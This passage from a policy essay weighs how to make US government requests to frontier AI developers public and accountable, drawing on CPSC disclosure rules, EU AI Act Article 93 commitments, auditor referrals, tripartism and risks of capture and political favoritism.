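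Section 6(b) also gives the agency a reason to soften its wording or accept a weaker plan when bargaining, because it can issue an agreed press release faster than a disputed one. In the Rock 'n Play case, *Consumer Reports* got the agency's data only through an accidental leak. The section's limits also cover freedom of information requests. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that they applied to television accident reports that consumer groups had requested.

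The section protects companies from false accusations, which can ruin a small one. The CPSC can shorten the wait when safety requires it, and its growing use of public warnings shows that the limits don't stop an agency determined to warn the public. A sensible AI law could keep the accuracy check but give the company only two or three days to respond and no power to delay an urgent warning.

The secrecy clause in the AI Kill Switch Act would let the government refuse requests for a company's information, but it doesn't clearly forbid officials from choosing to release it. Although other laws protect trade secrets, an official might still publicize an embarrassing incident at one company and stay silent about a similar one at another.

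### Making a deal binding and public

An official may announce an agreement without making it enforceable. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act addresses this problem for the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission, which enforces the law, can start a "structured dialogue" with a developer before asking it to fix, restrict or withdraw a model. If the developer offers commitments that would reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare that it sees no grounds for further action.

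The Commission gets promises it can enforce with fines, and the developer gets written terms and some assurance that the case is over. Anthropic had less certainty in June, because Lutnick's letter gave no criteria for judging whether the company had kept its promises.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models only in August 2026, so nobody knows how well Article 93 will work. EU competition law has a similar procedure with a longer history. In January 2024, Apple offered to let rival payment apps use the iPhone's tap-to-pay technology. The Commission asked other companies for comments, Apple improved its offer, and in July the Commission made the improved offer binding for ten years. The comments gave the Commission information it might not have got from Apple. Article 93 doesn't itself require the Commission to consult other companies or publish the commitments, so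 a binding deal could still be secret.

In 2022, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended that agencies adopt policies on posting enforcement settlements on their websites while protecting sensitive information. Posting settlements with AI developers would let outsiders compare what a developer had promised with what it later did. It would also make it harder for officials to slip in demands unrelated to the danger.

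But a developer that agrees to limit a model after a phone call has no enforcement proceeding to settle, so a publication rule would have to cover any such agreement that a federal official had asked for. Even then, the two sides could write something vague, such as a promise to "continue working together on safety". The rule should require them to state the danger, each promise and how anyone could tell that the developer had kept it.

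### Publishing after a delay

Officials sometimes have a good reason to delay publishing a warning. If a hacker can get past a model's safeguards, publishing the method before the developer has fixed the problem could cause the harm the warning was meant to prevent. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that releases a model confidentially for security reasons can already postpone its public risk report until a wider release, but must send the report to the Commerce Department first.

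Congress could treat requests to developers similarly. The relevant committees would learn of a request within three days, and the public would learn of it after, say, 90 days. Wiretapping is a precedent for this kind of delayed disclosure. A wiretap is useless if the target knows about it, but the federal courts still publish a yearly report on how many wiretaps judges approved, and the law generally requires investigators to tell targets afterward.

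Officials could keep extending the delay. At Davis-Besse, the NRC did not publish its reasons until a year after the deal. A fixed publication date works better if officials need approval from someone outside the department, such as a judge, to postpone it. Withholding only the technical details would also remove much of the reason for a long delay, because the public can learn that officials asked OpenAI to limit a launch without learning how to attack anyone.

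### Auditors with a duty to speak up

Every remedy so far relies on an official or a company to create a record. The FRONTIER Act would require outside auditors, who could be a third source. They would have to refer any imminent danger to the commerce secretary within 72 hours of finding it, and each referral would record when the government was told. If the secretary did nothing and the model later caused harm, the department would find it hard to claim that nobody had warned it.

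Financial auditors have a comparable duty. Since 1995, US law has required them to alert the securities regulator when they find a serious illegal act and the company won't deal with it or report it. Auditors seldom did so in the early years, because the company pays them and can replace them.

AI auditors would face the same pressure, and perhaps more, because they would have so few clients. The bill tries to limit this pressure with rules on conflicts of interest, a yearly GAO report on auditors' independence and a license the government can revoke. It also largely protects auditors from lawsuits over disasters involving models they have assessed. That might make them more willing to take on the work, but it might also give them less reason to do it carefully.

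The bill also doesn't expressly require the secretary to tell Congress about a referral, and it exempts the auditor's reports from freedom of information requests. But state attorneys general can sign up to receive referrals, so officials who don't answer to the secretary could learn that an auditor had reported a danger.

### Giving outsiders a seat at the table

Ayres and Braithwaite, who argue that cooperation and capture grow under the same conditions, would go much further. Their proposal, which they call tripartism, gives a public interest group three rights:

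1. It can see all the information that the regulator has.
2. It can take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company.
3. It can sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator.

The rights depend on one another. Without the agency's information, the group can't tell whether a deal is weak, and without the right to sue, the agency and the company can ignore it. A company that wants a lenient deal has to win over the group as well as the agency. Because it might succeed, Ayres and Braithwaite want rival groups to be able to compete for the role and replace a group that becomes too lenient.

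US mine safety law applies a small part of this idea by letting a representative of the miners accompany a federal inspector. That representative has an obvious claim to be there. With frontier AI, almost everyone might be at risk, and it's less clear who should speak for them. One group might care most about engineered viruses, another about hacking, and another about keeping models widely available.

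A group that distrusts all AI companies might also sue over every compromise. Developers would then have little reason to cooperate, which would undo the benefits of starting gently. Many negotiations would involve secrets that could help an attacker or a competitor, or would take place within a few hours, as on June 12, when there was hardly time to brief a third party.

A weaker version seems more practical. Congress could choose two or three organizations with technical staff and security clearances, let them see the requests and agreements within a week, and allow them to publish an unclassified opinion. The organizations could not block a quick fix, but officials would know that competent reviewers would read the terms. METR's work on the Hugging Face break-in suggests that such groups have the skills, although METR was there at OpenAI's invitation, which a group with a legal right of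 access wouldn't need.

### Would companies stop cooperating?

The main objection to disclosure is that companies settle early partly to avoid publicity. If a request becomes public anyway, they may fight it or stop telling officials about problems.

The first worry depends on what the government publishes. In the earlier bargaining example, a company facing a 30 percent chance of an order would spend up to $35 million on a voluntary step. Suppose publicity would cost it another $10 million.

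| What the government publishes | Most the company will spend |
|---|---|
| Only orders | $38 million |
| Orders and agreements | $28 million |
| Every request, whatever the company does | $35 million |

When the government publishes only orders, refusing carries a 30 percent chance of bad publicity, which adds $3 million to what the company will offer to reach an agreement. If the government also publishes agreements, agreeing becomes more embarrassing than refusing, so the company offers much less. If it publishes every request, the company gets the publicity whether it agrees or refuses, and its offer is only $3 million lower than when only orders are published. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that publishing agreements without requests could be worse than publishing both.

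The second worry is more serious, because officials can't make a request until they know about the danger. Short and Toffel's work on environmental violations suggests that lower penalties would do more than secrecy to encourage reporting. But most of those violations were minor, and a developer may feel differently about telling the government that its best model can help make a weapon.

Publicity could be worthwhile even if it led companies to report fewer dangers early. Suppose that companies confidentially report 60 out of 100 dangers, and that officials get an adequate fix for half of those reported, or 30. If publicity raised the share of adequate fixes to 65 percent, the public would be better off as long as companies still reported at least 47 dangers. Nobody knows the real figures for AI. A reasonable compromise would keep a developer's own early reports confidential, as the FRONTIER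 Act mostly does, but publish what officials ask for after reading them.

### Industry capture and political favoritism

Most of these remedies are designed to prevent capture by the industry, which is a different problem from political favoritism. An official who plays favorites may be tough on a company that has criticized the president and lenient with one that has donated money, even if their models are equally dangerous.

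The current framework shows signs of both capture and favoritism. The largest developers commented on the rules before anyone else saw them, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that open-source developers were largely left out, which could lead to capture. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The Center for American Progress points out that officials could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a model but deny it to the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would have no reliable way to find out.

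The worry extends beyond the president's opponents. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that a well-meant "regulatory choke point" will become a tool of political power for whichever administration inherits it.

| Remedy | Against capture | Against favoritism | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that count requests | Reveal an agency that asks often and settles for little | Help only if they name companies | Officials avoid making a record |
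| Binding, published commitments | Let outsiders judge the terms | Let rivals compare their terms | The promises are too vague to check |
| Delayed publication | Still useful later | May come after an election or a product launch | Officials keep extending the delay |
| Auditors' referrals | Useful if auditors are independent | Useful if someone besides the secretary sees them | Companies pay the auditors |
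| Public interest groups | Useful if the groups are independent and have real rights | Useful only if the president doesn't choose them | Groups become too friendly or too hostile |

A report that omits company names could expose a captured agency by showing that officials made 12 requests and got what they wanted in three. But it would not show that all three successful requests went to companies out of favor with the White House.

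Favoritism is easier to spot when officials have to apply the same published test to every company. The FRONTIER Act partly requires this. If the secretary has published methods for assessing a danger, a final order must come with a technical assessment that applies them, and Congress gets a copy. But the secretary doesn't have to publish any methods, can issue a provisional order without an assessment, and can overrule the under secretary responsible for AI security.

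Court review protects companies that officials single out, but it doesn't catch favoritism, because a favored developer won't sue over its own good treatment and the bill gives its rivals no right to sue. Somebody outside the administration needs to know when officials had evidence of a danger and chose not to act. Auditors' referrals could give state attorneys general that information. Attorneys general have political ambitions of their own, but they are suited to this role since most are elected, they come from both parties, and a president can't fire them.
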